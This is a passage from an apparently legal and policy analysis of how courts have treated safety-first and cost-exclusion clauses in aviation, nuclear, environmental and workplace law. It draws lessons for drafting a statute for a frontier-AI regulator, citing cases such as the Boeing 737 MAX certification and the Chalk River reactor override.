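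Mrs Justice Thornton called the safety duty "primary" and the others "subsidiary", which confirms the ranking, but she dismissed the society's claim. The CAA had found that the plan would maintain a high standard of safety, and had never said that efficiency mattered more, so the society had to show that this finding was irrational. The judge gave the CAA extra latitude because airspace design is a technical subject, and she noted that section 70 prescribes no method for assessing safety. The CAA's own lawyer accepted that one of the society's experts held a tenable view of the danger, but the judge held that a court should not choose between tenable views.

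The ranking also counted against the society's argument that the CAA had ignored the plan's effects on the club, including its financial survival. These effects came under the lower duties, but the judge found that the society's concerns about them stemmed from its fears about safety. The CAA had lawfully rejected those fears under the safety duty, so it did not have to accept them when it applied the lower duties. By the same logic, once an AI regulator had lawfully found a model safe, opponents could not reintroduce the alleged danger as a cost to other businesses.

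An AI regulator would also depend heavily on evidence from the developer. Under the reasoning in *Lasham*, it could probably rely on the developer's tests without repeating them, as long as its experts found them convincing. Such reliance was more reassuring at Farnborough, where the CAA knew the airspace well and would review the change using data from its first 12 months. Regulators have much less experience of frontier models, and a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot take them back. If legislators want the regulator to test a model independently, the statute should say so.

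A 2026 case also depended partly on whether a safety assessment was rational. The High Court upheld the CAA's assessment of civilian flights at RAF Northolt after private airport operators challenged it, according to CMS's *High Court upholds CAA's safety assessment of civil aviation operations*.

### Section 9A in the Australian courts

The strongest judicial statement about a priority clause comes from the Federal Court of Australia's *Anderson v Civil Aviation Safety Authority* (2013). The Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) cancelled helicopter pilot John Anderson's commercial licence after a court found that he had committed several aviation offences. A tribunal upheld the decision, partly because he had not disclosed his medical conditions. Anderson appealed, arguing among other things that the tribunal should have considered the hardship he would suffer. CASA argued that the law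 forbade the tribunal to consider hardship at all.

Justice Jagot rejected both arguments. The tribunal could consider hardship when deciding whether to cancel, suspend or vary the licence, but did not have to. It had to treat safety as the most important consideration, and "any deviation from that statutory direction" would be an error of law, so a court could overturn a decision that ranked hardship above safety. Anderson lost because the tribunal did not have to consider hardship. Nobody had ranked hardship above safety, so Jagot did not need the point about safety to decide the case.

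She also held that section 9A binds the tribunal as well as CASA. In a case brought by a Mr Sullivan, the Federal Court of Australia likewise held that the same statutory provisions bind both bodies. The tribunal must therefore also put safety first when a licence holder appeals.

The clause has been more useful to CASA when someone has accused it of being too cautious. Angel Flight, a charity, arranges for volunteer pilots to fly patients from rural Australia to medical appointments. Two of its flights crashed, in 2011 and 2017, killing six people. In 2019 CASA imposed conditions on all such flights. Private pilots needed at least 400 hours' experience, for example, and nobody could fly at night by sight alone.

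Angel Flight argued that CASA had no statistical evidence that these flights were unusually dangerous. Its analyst, who was also one of its directors, calculated 40 fatal accidents per million flying hours, against about 20 for private flying generally, and said the difference was not statistically significant. CASA had found a much larger gap when it measured by departures instead of flying hours, but conceded that two crashes made a very small sample. It relied more on its experts' view of the risks. Volunteers often flew to unfamiliar places without an airline's support, and might feel pressure to complete a flight because the passenger was ill.

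The Federal Court of Australia upheld the conditions in *Angel Flight Australia v Civil Aviation Safety Authority* (2021). Justice Anderson held that CASA needed a rational and reasonable basis for its view of the risk but did not need statistical proof. He cited section 9A, the Act's main object and the wording of the power to impose conditions as signs that Parliament wanted CASA to prevent accidents, so section 9A supported the result but did not decide it. CASA made the conditions before Parliament added the duty to consider cost, so the case did not test how much difference that duty makes.

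This ruling is encouraging for a regulator of frontier AI, which may need to act before there have been enough accidents to produce useful statistics. An English court would not have to follow the ruling, but a clause like section 9A would at least help the regulator answer a developer who demanded proof of past harm before accepting any restriction.

Another Australian case, *Nam v Civil Aviation Safety Authority* (2026), involved Oliver Nam, a pilot who took Ritalin for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). A tribunal found that neither the condition nor the drug made him fail the medical standards, but CASA still refused him a medical certificate. It relied on a regulation that lets it grant an authorisation only if doing so "would not be likely to have an adverse effect" on air safety. A second tribunal agreed with CASA, and Justice Hespe of the Federal Court dismissed Nam's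 appeal.

According to HWL Ebsworth's *Federal Court confirms CASA's residual safety discretion in licensing decisions*, the court reasoned that detailed medical standards may not cover every medical risk, so CASA might still need a power to refuse. The court read the regulation in light of section 9A, but the power came from the regulation itself. The second tribunal had found that nobody knew whether high altitude changed how the body processes the drug, so CASA could neither evaluate nor manage the risk. HWL Ebsworth concluded that decision makers may refuse a certificate when a risk is unresolved. That may be right, but the case is weaker authority on how much uncertainty justifies a refusal, because Nam had not contested the tribunal's findings of fact.

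For AI, this regulation may be a better template than section 9A. A regulator can publish tests for known dangers, but a new model may have a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for. If the statute required approval whenever a model passed the published tests, the regulator would have to approve that model anyway.

### American trucks and trains

The regulator did lose *Public Citizen v Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2004), but not because of the "highest priority" clause. The trucking agency had raised the daily driving limit from 10 hours to 11, while also requiring longer rest between shifts. Safety campaigners challenged the rule, and the federal appeals court in Washington struck it down under a separate statute that required the agency to ensure that driving did not harm truckers' health. The agency said it had considered health as part of road safety, but the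 court held that the effect of tired drivers on safety is a different question from the effect of the job on drivers. The court also criticised the agency's case for the eleventh hour of driving, but did not rest its decision on those criticisms.

The campaigners' victory did not shorten the working day. Congress kept the rule in force while the agency rewrote it, and the new version still allowed 11 hours. In 2007 the same court struck down that limit too, because the agency had not let the public comment on its method for estimating crash risk. In 2013 it upheld most of a later rule, which again allowed 11 hours. As in *Bracking*, the Independent Living Fund case, the challengers won little more than a reconsideration.

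A 2021 rail case fits this pattern. The rail agency had dropped a proposal to require at least two crew members on most trains and declared that its decision overrode state laws on crew size. Another federal appeals court set the decision aside because the agency had not consulted properly or justified its choice. But the court did not hold that an agency with safety as its highest priority had to adopt the two-person rule.

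### What made a clause usable in court

The requirements that decided these cases were narrower than the priority clauses. The American trucking agency had to consider drivers' health, and it had not. CASA could grant Nam's certificate only if doing so was unlikely to make flying less safe, and it was not satisfied of that. In each case the court could enforce the requirement without assessing the risk itself. Deciding whether a regulator has given safety a high enough priority is much harder, and courts will usually defer to the regulator's experts on that question.

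The general clauses were still useful for interpreting other powers. In *Angel Flight* and *Nam*, section 9A helped a cautious regulator defend itself, and an AI regulator would value that protection if a wealthy developer sued over a refusal. The clause in *Lasham* was much less help to people who thought the regulator was not cautious enough. Courts defer to a technical regulator whether it is strict or lenient, so a priority clause is likely to do more to protect a regulator that wants to put safety first than to restrain one that does not.

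Section 70 made the CAA's reasoning easier to check because it separates the safety duty from the lower duties. The CAA recorded a conclusion on safety before turning to efficiency and the needs of aircraft operators. If it had only judged that the benefits outweighed the risks overall, the society could have argued that it had misread the Act. Australia's clause has no separate safety step, but it covers every competing consideration and binds the appeal tribunal.

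Even with all these features, a regulator that worded its reasons carefully could still favour growth. It could find that a product was safe enough and then approve it for the sake of growth, as the law allowed. To make that harder, legislators would have to specify what must be proved before the regulator can call a product safe, and who must prove it.

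## Can a statute stop safety being traded against cost?

Courts rarely second-guess how a regulator has applied a priority clause, so legislators may prefer to bar the regulator from considering cost at all. Judges can enforce a bar more easily, because any consideration of cost is then a legal error. Most of the leading cases are American, since the US Congress has written several statutes that require a level of protection without mentioning cost.

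### The dam and the snail darter

In 1967 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned corporation, began building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River. Six years later a zoologist found an unknown three-inch fish, the snail darter, in the stretch of river the dam would turn into a reservoir. Congress passed the Endangered Species Act about four months later. Section 7 required federal agencies to "insure" that their actions "do not jeopardize the continued existence" of an endangered species or destroy its critical habitat.

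When opponents of the dam took TVA to trial in 1976, the project was about 80% complete. TVA had spent $78 million and would lose about $53 million in commitments if it stopped. The trial judge accepted that the dam would probably wipe out the fish, but thought it unreasonable to halt a project so late. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the dam. Chief Justice Burger held that Congress had meant to reverse the trend towards extinction "whatever the cost". He refused to weigh the fish against the money, because Congress had treated the value of an endangered species as "incalculable" and had given judges no authority to make "such fine utilitarian calculations".

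Burger relied partly on words that Congress had left out. A 1966 Act had required agencies to protect species only "insofar as is practicable and consistent with" their primary purposes. Bills introduced in 1973 had similar wording, and a Sierra Club witness warned that it would let agencies put their other purposes first in every conflict. Congress dropped the wording, and the Court treated the omission as deliberate. Phrases such as "so far as practicable" can let a regulator trade safety against cost, even when they look harmless in a draft.

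Congress responded in 1978 by creating a committee of senior officials that could grant exemptions. According to the Department of the Interior's *Endangered Species Committee Completes Report on Grayrocks and Tellico* (1979), the committee had to find that a project had no reasonable alternative, that its benefits "clearly outweigh" those of alternatives that would conserve the species, and that it was in the public interest. The committee was free to consider money, but in January 1979 it unanimously refused to exempt Tellico. Its staff had compared finishing the dam with partly removing it and developing the valley around a free-flowing river, and found the two options about equally good economically. The committee did exempt a dam in Wyoming, on condition that its builders limited their water use and paid $7.5 million into a fund for whooping crane habitat.

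Tellico's supporters then went back to Congress. *Public Law 96-69* (1979), a spending Act, directed TVA to finish the dam "notwithstanding" the Endangered Species Act "or any other law". According to LCV's *Endangered Species* (1979), an entry in a campaign group's record of congressional votes, the Senate accepted the exemption by 48 votes to 44, and President Carter signed the bill although his administration had opposed the exemption. No wording in the Endangered Species Act could have prevented this, since a legislature can always override its own statute. But the Act's absolute rule meant that TVA could not make the decision itself, and that senators had to vote on it by name.

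The exemption committee still exists, and its recent use shows why exceptions need careful drafting. It granted only two exemptions in its first 47 years, in 1979 and 1992. On 31 March 2026 it granted a third, for oil and gas operations in the Gulf of Mexico, under a separate provision that requires it to exempt anything the Secretary of Defense finds necessary for national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee ("God Squad") Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) notes that the Act does not say clearly whether the committee must follow its usual process in such a case. Government scientists had found that, without precautions, these operations could threaten the survival of Rice's whale, of which about 51 remain. Companies had been drilling with those precautions in place, but the Secretary argued that lawsuits might still halt production, which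 would harm the armed forces and benefit Iran and Russia.

The exemption has already weakened legal challenges. In June a judge ruled that it made a lawsuit over the scientists' analysis moot (Farah, 2026, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*). In November a judge dismissed a challenge to the exemption itself because conservation groups had brought it in the wrong court (Mike-DefendAnimals, 2026, *Judge Dismisses Gulf Wildlife Exemption Suit, Citing Appeals-Court Jurisdiction*). No judge has yet ruled on whether the exemption is lawful. The committee's order keeps some protective measures.

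An AI statute with a similar provision would be easy to escape, because almost any frontier developer could argue that its models matter to national security. Legislators who want a security exception could hold it to the same test as other exceptions, including a search for alternatives and a duty to reduce the harm.

### "To the extent feasible"

Workers who breathe cotton dust can develop byssinosis, or brown lung. By the late 1970s an estimated 35,000 current and former American mill workers, about one in 12, had its most disabling form. The federal workplace safety agency set strict limits on the dust and expected compliance to cost the industry $656.5 million. Manufacturers argued that the agency first had to show a reasonable relationship between that cost and the benefits.

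The U.S. Occupational Safety and Health Act required the agency, when regulating toxic materials, to set the standard that "most adequately assures, to the extent feasible", that no employee will suffer material impairment of health. In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by five votes to three that "feasible" meant "capable of being done". On this reading, Congress had already weighed costs against benefits and put workers' health above every consideration except those that made protecting it unachievable. If the industry could achieve a limit of 500 micrograms of dust per cubic metre, the agency had to choose that limit even if a comparison of costs and benefits supported 1,000.

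The majority also compared the statute with others in which Congress had clearly asked for costs to be weighed against benefits. The Flood Control Act of 1936 allowed projects whose benefits exceeded their estimated costs, and some consumer safety law used the phrase "unreasonable risk" to call for similar balancing. A drafter who wants to exclude cost should therefore avoid the word "unreasonable".

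Cost still matters under a feasibility test, but only as a limit on what an industry can bear. This test worked for cotton mills, which could install ventilation and change how they swept the floor. It could fail badly for frontier AI, because it governs how much effort a company makes without guaranteeing any particular level of safety. If the best available safeguard left a model very dangerous, a duty to make it safe "to the extent feasible" would still let the developer install the safeguard and release the model.

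It can also require too much, because a rich developer might be able to afford a precaution that costs billions and achieves almost nothing. The Court suggested some limits. The agency could regulate only significant risks, and it might not be able to insist on five respirators if one protected a worker just as well.

### "Adequate protection" in nuclear power

American nuclear law bars the regulator from considering cost up to a certain level of safety and allows it to do so beyond that level. A dispute over "backfits", which are safety improvements to plants that already have a licence, made the boundary clear. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, some official reports accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of neglecting old plants, while others accused it of ordering expensive changes indiscriminately. In 1985 the Commission adopted a rule that it would order a backfit only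 if the change made people substantially safer and the improvement justified the cost.

In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the campaign group's argument that the Atomic Energy Act never allowed the Commission to consider cost, but still struck down the rule. Judge Mikva explained that the Act had two tiers. One section required the Commission to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety without considering cost. Another let it order further precautions, and there it could weigh cost as strictly as it liked.

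The 1985 rule seemed to respect this division, because it did not apply the cost test to backfits that a plant needed in order to avoid "undue risk". But the Commission told the court that it would consider cost whenever it changed the meaning of "undue risk". The expense to operators could therefore stop the Commission from raising the standard, even though it could not excuse an operator from meeting the existing one. The court barred the Commission from considering cost either when it defined the standard or when it enforced it. The court also found the rule so vague that it suspected the vagueness was deliberate.

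According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's backfitting guidelines, the Commission rewrote the rule in 1988 to exclude cost when "ensuring, defining, or redefining" adequate protection. The campaigners challenged the new version in the D.C. Circuit and lost (*Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*). The word "redefining" would be especially important for AI, because a regulator would have to revise its safety threshold often as models changed. A ban on considering cost that covered only individual decisions would therefore soon protect very little.

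Mikva also drew on a 1961 Supreme Court case in which three trade unions objected that the Commission's predecessor had let a company start building a reactor before anyone had established that it would be safe to run. They feared that officials would find it hard to refuse an operating licence once the company had spent a fortune on the plant. The Court allowed construction to go ahead because the law forbade officials to consider that investment later, and the company knew it was building at its own risk. AI developers are in a similar position, since they pay for most of a model's training before anyone decides whether they may release it.

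Lawyers can dispute how much the 1987 case settled. Mikva called the ban on considering cost a holding and struck down the rule on that ground. Judge Williams agreed that the Commission had to clarify the rule, but he called the majority's discussion of "adequate protection" dictum (remarks that do not bind later courts), because the Commission had not claimed the power to consider cost under that section.

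### Clean air, mercury and benzene

The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to set national limits on air pollution that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the agency could not consider cost when it set these limits. Other parts of the Act expressly mention cost, and Justice Scalia thought Congress would not have left such an important power to be inferred from vague words about health. States could still consider cost when deciding which polluters had to cut their emissions.

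The same Act produced the opposite result where Congress used looser wording, telling the agency to regulate mercury and other hazardous emissions from power stations if this was "appropriate and necessary". The agency decided that cost was irrelevant to whether it should regulate, and that it could consider cost later, when it set the limits. It estimated that the rules would cost $9.6 billion a year. The benefits it could measure from cutting the hazardous pollutants were only $4 million to $6 million, though it expected far larger health benefits from the reduction in other pollution.

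In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the US Supreme Court held, five to four, that the agency should have considered cost from the start, because "appropriate" naturally covers a decision's disadvantages as well as its advantages. The dissenting justices agreed that the agency could not ignore cost, but thought it was enough to consider it later. A clause telling an AI regulator to impose "appropriate safeguards" would probably make cost relevant for the same reason, at least in an American court.

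Even a statute that uses the word "safe" can allow some risk. In the benzene case of 1980, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the workplace safety agency's rule cutting the permitted exposure to benzene, which causes leukaemia, from ten parts per million to one. The leading opinion, which only three of the nine justices supported in full, held that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", and that the agency had to find a significant risk at the old limit before lowering it. The agency had instead relied on assumptions about what low exposures might do.

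That reasoning protects industry from rules aimed at trivial risks, but it also puts the burden of proof on the regulator, which would be a serious handicap where the risk is hard to measure. The nuclear statute puts the burden on the applicant instead, because the Commission must find that a plant offers adequate protection before licensing it. An AI regulator that had to prove a model unsafe could lose for lack of evidence, even if its statute never mentioned cost.

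| Subject | Main wording | Can cost reduce the protection required? | Where else cost can count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endangered species | "do not jeopardize" | No | In an application for an exemption |
| Cotton dust | "to the extent feasible" | Only if the industry could not bear it | Possibly in choosing between equally protective methods |
| Nuclear plants | "adequate protection" | No | In deciding whether to order extra safety |
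| Air quality | Protect health with an adequate margin of safety | No | In the states' plans for meeting the limits |
| Power-station emissions | "appropriate and necessary" | Yes, and the agency must consider it | In setting the limits |

### The effect of *Loper Bright*

For 40 years, American courts generally accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. This was called *Chevron* deference, after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now find the best interpretation themselves. An agency's view may persuade them, but they don't have to accept it just because it is reasonable.

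An agency under pressure to help industry therefore has less chance of reinterpreting a safety statute to let cost in. But a cautious agency can no longer rely on deference either. If Congress passed an AI statute that was unclear about cost, and the regulator read it as excluding cost, a developer would only have to convince a judge that another reading was better. The court in the 1987 nuclear case interpreted the statute itself, over Williams's objection, so its reasoning depends less on deference than that of many decisions from the period.

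Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give an agency discretion, and the Court mentioned "appropriate" and "reasonable" as words that may do so. A judge then checks that the agency has stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. "Adequate" could work the same way. If so, the regulator would decide how much protection is adequate, and the court would decide whether the law allows cost to influence that choice. A drafter can avoid a dispute over cost by stating in the statute that the regulator must not consider it.

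The change matters less in Britain, where judges have generally decided for themselves what a statute means. But a British drafter has the same reason to be explicit. If the statute doesn't mention cost, the regulator could be free to consider it, particularly if the growth duty applies.

### The European rule

EU law has a general principle that public health takes precedence over economic considerations. The usual authority is *Artegodan v Commission* (2002), a case about the European Commission's order that member states withdraw long-prescribed appetite suppressants from sale. The EU's Court of First Instance said that authorities must put the protection of health, safety and the environment before economic interests, and may act before scientists are certain of a danger. It added that officials deciding whether a medicine may stay on the market should consider only public health.

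The Commission nevertheless lost. The court found that it had no power to make the decision, and that the withdrawal would have been unlawful anyway because there was no new evidence about the drugs, only a change in medical opinion about how to judge their effectiveness. On appeal, the Court of Justice upheld the result on the question of power alone. The precedence rule is well established as a principle, but in its best-known case the court still overturned the cautious decision.

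Proportionality limits the rule further. An EU measure must be suitable for its purpose, go no further than necessary, and impose no burdens out of proportion to its aims. Two months before *Artegodan*, in a case brought by Pfizer, the same court upheld a ban on feeding farm animals an antibiotic that scientists feared might make bacteria resistant to human medicines. The court accepted that protecting health can justify heavy losses for a company. But it also held that a regulator cannot act on a purely hypothetical risk or aim for zero risk, and it described weighing costs and benefits as one way of applying proportionality.

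The European principle is thus closer to giving health very heavy weight than to the American bans on considering cost. A developer could not defeat a restriction merely by showing that it was expensive, but would have a better chance by showing that a cheaper one would protect people equally well or that the regulator had no real evidence of danger.

### The case against absolute priority

Williams thought the majority in the nuclear case had been reckless, because its ruling could turn the Act into a "suicide pact". He imagined a safety measure that would save a few lives at great expense, during an energy shortage much worse than those of the 1970s. If the measure kept nuclear plants closed, the lack of power and the damage to the economy might kill more people than the measure saved. A Commission that had to ignore cost would still have to order it.

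He also argued from a more ordinary case. Suppose engineers invent a safety device that is cheap to build into a new reactor but very expensive to add to an old one. A Commission that could never consider cost would have to require the device in every plant, which might force old ones to close, or in none, which would leave people near new plants with less protection than they could easily have had. The same problem could arise with a safeguard that developers can build into a new AI model but can add to existing ones only by retraining them.

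The cotton manufacturers argued that money spent on one hazard can't be spent on others. A factory that spends everything on removing the last trace of dust may have nothing left to repair a dangerous machine. The Supreme Court answered that this argument belonged to other parts of the Act, which might let the agency consider cost when deciding which hazards to regulate. That is a fair reading of the statute, but it doesn't solve the problem for a regulator that must ignore cost in every decision.

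Absolute rules can also cause paralysis. If a law forbids a regulator to do anything that might cause a disaster, and both approving and refusing a model might cause one, the regulator has no lawful option. Strict priority avoids this problem, because one option must still be the safest. But the regulator may not know which it is, and can always justify another year of tests. Delay is also risky if the product would have prevented deaths, or if less careful developers abroad release something similar first.

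In *Taming Leviathan*, Kingman and Vadera add a political reason to worry about excessive caution. They argue that government faces constant pressure to regulate, but the cost falls on businesses, consumers and public services rather than on departments' budgets, so regulation becomes the "first and easiest response" to a perceived risk. They report that the number of UK regulators has grown by more than 30% since 2000, and that the smallest firms spend around 18 times as much time per employee on compliance as medium-sized ones. They want ministers to explain the trade-offs and defend proportionate risk-taking. On this view, banning a regulator from considering cost would remove one of the few things that make it hesitate to add rules.

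Kingman and Vadera's account of the incentives is plausible, and it would apply to an AI regulator, which would not pay for the safeguards it ordered. But their figures measure the amount and cost of regulation, so they cannot show that any particular safety limit is too strict. A regulator of frontier AI would also face pressure to be lenient, from rich developers and from ministers who want investment. The argument is a good reason to make the regulator justify its demands, but a weaker reason to allow a dangerous release because the developer would profit from it.

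### A threshold with room above it

The two tiers of American nuclear law avoid much of this criticism because they work as a safety threshold. The Commission can approve plants that carry some risk, but it cannot use cost to excuse a plant that falls short of adequate protection. It could also require Williams's device in new reactors only, as long as the old ones are already adequately safe.

In the invented AI example, cost affects the regulator's decision only once a release has met the 0.2% risk threshold. Full release carried a 1% risk, so the developer would have to reduce that risk to the threshold, however much this cost, or give up full release. Restricted release passed, with a risk of 0.1%. A further safeguard that halved this risk would reduce the expected loss from the £200 billion disaster by £100 million, so the regulator could sensibly order it if it cost less than that.

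Williams's energy shortage is a harder case, because the deaths he imagined would come from enforcing the threshold itself. A statute could let the regulator weigh a decision's direct benefits to safety against its direct harms to safety, while excluding money. The EU's rules on medicines do something like this. Officials compare a drug's benefits to patients with its dangers and ignore the manufacturer's sales. In the litigation that led to *Whitman*, the lower court told the agency to consider whether ground-level ozone, which damages the lungs, also shields people from ultraviolet light. Similarly, an AI regulator could consider that a model would help hospitals or repair security flaws.

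This opening has to be narrow, because almost any economic gain can be described as a gain in safety. Richer people tend to live longer, so a developer could claim that its model would save lives by making the country richer. The industry groups in *Whitman* argued similarly that the cost of clean air could harm health by closing businesses. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, partly because such indirect effects could cancel out the findings about pollution. A drafter could limit the regulator to considering safety effects that come directly from using the product or from withholding it.

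A threshold also leaves open how to choose the permitted level of risk without considering cost. The Commission observed in 1973 that a nuclear plant "is no safer because it is needed", but how much risk people will accept usually depends on what they get in return. A regulator that must ignore those benefits has no obvious reason to permit any risk. In *Whitman*, Justice Breyer suggested that officials could consider which risks the public ordinarily tolerates. This gives them a starting point, although people tolerate the risks of driving largely because cars are useful.

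The cotton dust case suggests a better answer, in which the legislature weighs safety against cost itself and gives the regulator the result. Parliament could openly debate what the country would gain and lose, set a maximum risk in the Act, and forbid the regulator to consider cost when applying it. If Parliament bans the regulator from considering cost but lets it choose the limit, officials will leave cost out of their stated reasons, but they may still choose a looser limit because they know what a strict one would cost, and call it adequate.

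## How have safety-first mandates been defeated in practice?

A well-drafted ranking can still fail. The regulator may let the industry carry out its own checks, or do nothing about a danger. Ministers and legislators may overrule the regulator in one awkward case, or exempt a whole class of cases from the ranking. All four have happened, across aviation, nuclear power and river protection.

### Delegation: the Boeing 737 MAX

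The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 required the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to regulate aviation safety and promote aviation's development (Flying, *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?*). Critics attacked this dual mandate after ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in May 1996. That October, the *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996* cut most of the promotional wording and made safety and security the "highest priorities".

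The FAA kept part of its promotional role. Congress inserted "safety of" before "air commerce" in the heading of another section, according to a note in Justia's copy of the US Code, but under that section the FAA must still encourage the development of civil aeronautics.

In March 2017 the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of an aircraft first approved in 1967. The MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots and relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 false readings from a sensor set off MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, false readings set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which also crashed, killing 157 people.

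The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure spent 18 months investigating the 737 MAX crashes. Its report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It attributed the poor oversight to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) also lists production pressure and "conflicted representation" among the main factors.

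"Conflicted representation" refers to delegation, in which the FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing paid the salaries of the employees who did this work at the company, and any problem they raised could delay one of its most important products.

Although the committee's Democratic staff wrote the report and a reader might discount some of its language, its main argument relies on Boeing and the FAA's own claim that the certification complied with FAA regulations. If that is true, an agency whose highest priority was safety had rules that allowed it to certify an aircraft model that then crashed twice in five months.

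The 1996 ranking governed decisions by FAA officials, but Boeing's staff made many of the choices that determined how safe the aircraft was. FAA officials who didn't know how much control MCAS had over the aircraft never had to decide whether safety outranked Boeing's schedule. The ranking could therefore fail to protect passengers even if the FAA followed it in every decision that reached the agency.

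After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must individually approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and the Act penalises supervisors who interfere with their work. The FAA cannot delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Such assumptions were central to the crashes, because Boeing had expected pilots to recognise and correct a malfunction quickly.

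If Congress had included these rules in the 1996 Act, FAA engineers would have been much more likely to examine MCAS properly. But the 2020 Act only restricts delegation, because the FAA would need far more engineers to certify every part of every aircraft itself. A statute also can't do much about managers who sympathise with the company they supervise. The committee's report describes the FAA's history of bias towards Boeing, and a manager with that bias can read a full disclosure and still accept the company's view of it.

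An AI regulator would be tempted to delegate for the same reason as the FAA, since developers know their own models best and employ many of the people who can test them. Its statute could list the findings that its own staff must make, and require anyone acting on its behalf to put safety ahead of growth.

### Override: the reactor at Chalk River

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission insisted on its safety requirements, and the government overruled it. The Commission exists to "prevent unreasonable risk" to health, safety, the environment and national security. Its mandate includes no economic or political objectives, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Canada* (2009), a review by a team of mostly foreign regulators. On paper, that made it stronger than a mandate that includes growth but ranks safety above it.

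Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, ran a reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, that made isotopes for diagnosing and treating patients. Water had to keep flowing through the reactor even during a power cut, but in November 2007 the Commission's staff found that AECL had not connected two cooling pumps to the emergency power supply. AECL kept the reactor shut, and isotopes ran short.

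The Federal Court's *Keen v. Attorney General of Canada* (2009) sets out what happened next. AECL proposed restarting with one pump connected, dropped the idea, and then revived it on 7 December. The Commission replied that AECL would have to show at a hearing that this was safe, but offered to speed up the procedure. The next day, a Saturday, the Minister of Natural Resources asked for an immediate hearing. Linda Keen, the Commission's president, told him she was still waiting for AECL's application. AECL said it could supply the information by 13 December.

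On 10 December, the Government of Canada issued a binding instruction, the *Directive to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission Regarding the Health of Canadians* (2007), which required the Commission to "take into account" the health of patients who depended on isotopes. The Act allows only directives "of general application on broad policy matters". Ministers issued this one during a dispute over a single reactor, but its text doesn't mention Chalk River.

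The directive could not force a restart, because the Commission could have considered patients and still refused. Keen received the directive at 11 a.m. on 11 December, and ministers introduced an emergency bill that afternoon. The bill became law the next day as the Government of Canada's *An Act to permit the resumption and continuation of the operation* (2007). It let AECL run the reactor for 120 days despite the licence conditions about the pumps, provided AECL itself was "satisfied that it is safe to do so".

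The override was careful in one respect, because the Act named the conditions it suspended and left the Commission's other powers over AECL intact. An MP had asked Keen about a clause of this kind on the day the bill was introduced (openparliament.ca, 2007). But Parliament left the judgement about safety to the operator, which removed the independent check where it was most useful.

Chalk River is a poor example of growth defeating safety, because the government was worried about sick people, not AECL's profits. Both sides could claim to be protecting health, and the word "unreasonable" in the Commission's mandate left room for either view. The government also said that Keen had overlooked the Commission's power to act on its own initiative, according to World Nuclear News' *Fallout from isotope crisis hits top regulator*. Keen held that the law required strict adherence to the licence.

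The licence was part of the problem. Both organisations commissioned an independent review, Talisman International's *Atomic Energy of Canada Limited National Research Universal Reactor Safety System Upgrades* (2008). The court described the pump connections as a licence requirement, but Talisman found that the licence did not specify them in any detail and that the reactor's managers did not think they were compulsory. Some of the Commission's staff had known that the connections were missing and had not raised this with their managers. The Commission also had no established process for judging whether a reactor could safely run for a while outside the terms on which it was licensed.

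#### The removal of the president

On 27 December the minister wrote to Keen, questioning her judgement and warning that he might recommend her removal as president. She replied that he had not accused her of any misconduct and asked for an independent inquiry. On 15 January 2008 the cabinet removed her as president, saying she had shown too little leadership in the crisis. She remained an ordinary member of the Commission on about the same pay until she resigned that September.

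Keen challenged her removal in court and lost. Under the Act, members served "during good behaviour", so the government needed a proper reason to remove them, but the Act did not specify how secure the president's position was. In April 2009 Justice Hughes held that Keen had served as president "at pleasure", so the government could end the appointment if it gave her notice and considered her reply. He relied mainly on an earlier case about the vice-chairman of an immigration board, whose statute had the same gap. He did not decide whether Keen had been right about the reactor.

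Hughes added that the result would have been different if the president had also served during good behaviour. In his view, the government had not given adequate grounds, and its failure to discuss the matter further or hold an independent inquiry showed "a clear lack of fairness". These remarks were not necessary to the decision, but they suggest that a few more words in the statute could have saved Keen's position. Keen later told a parliamentary committee that the head of Canada's nuclear regulator was now effectively a political appointee.

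Two months after the ruling, the IAEA team concluded that the Commission was independent enough to meet international standards. It noted that the government could remove a member only for misconduct, but the ruling had shown that this protection covers a member's seat, not the presidency. As of June 2026, the appointments section of Canada's *Nuclear Safety and Control Act* (1997) still did not protect the president's tenure.

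A better statute could have given the president the same protection as the members, stated whether the Commission should count harm to people who go without a product, and created a fast procedure for temporary permissions, with a deadline and an independent safety assessment. That procedure might have let the Commission settle the dispute before Parliament became involved. AI legislation will need the same provisions if hospitals or power companies come to rely on a model that a regulator wants to switch off.

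Secure tenure would not have kept the reactor shut, because Parliament authorised the restart a month before Keen lost the presidency. It would matter more for later decisions, since a president who can lose the job over an unpopular refusal has a reason not to refuse. Nothing in the statute could have stopped Parliament from passing the emergency law, which the minister said every party supported.

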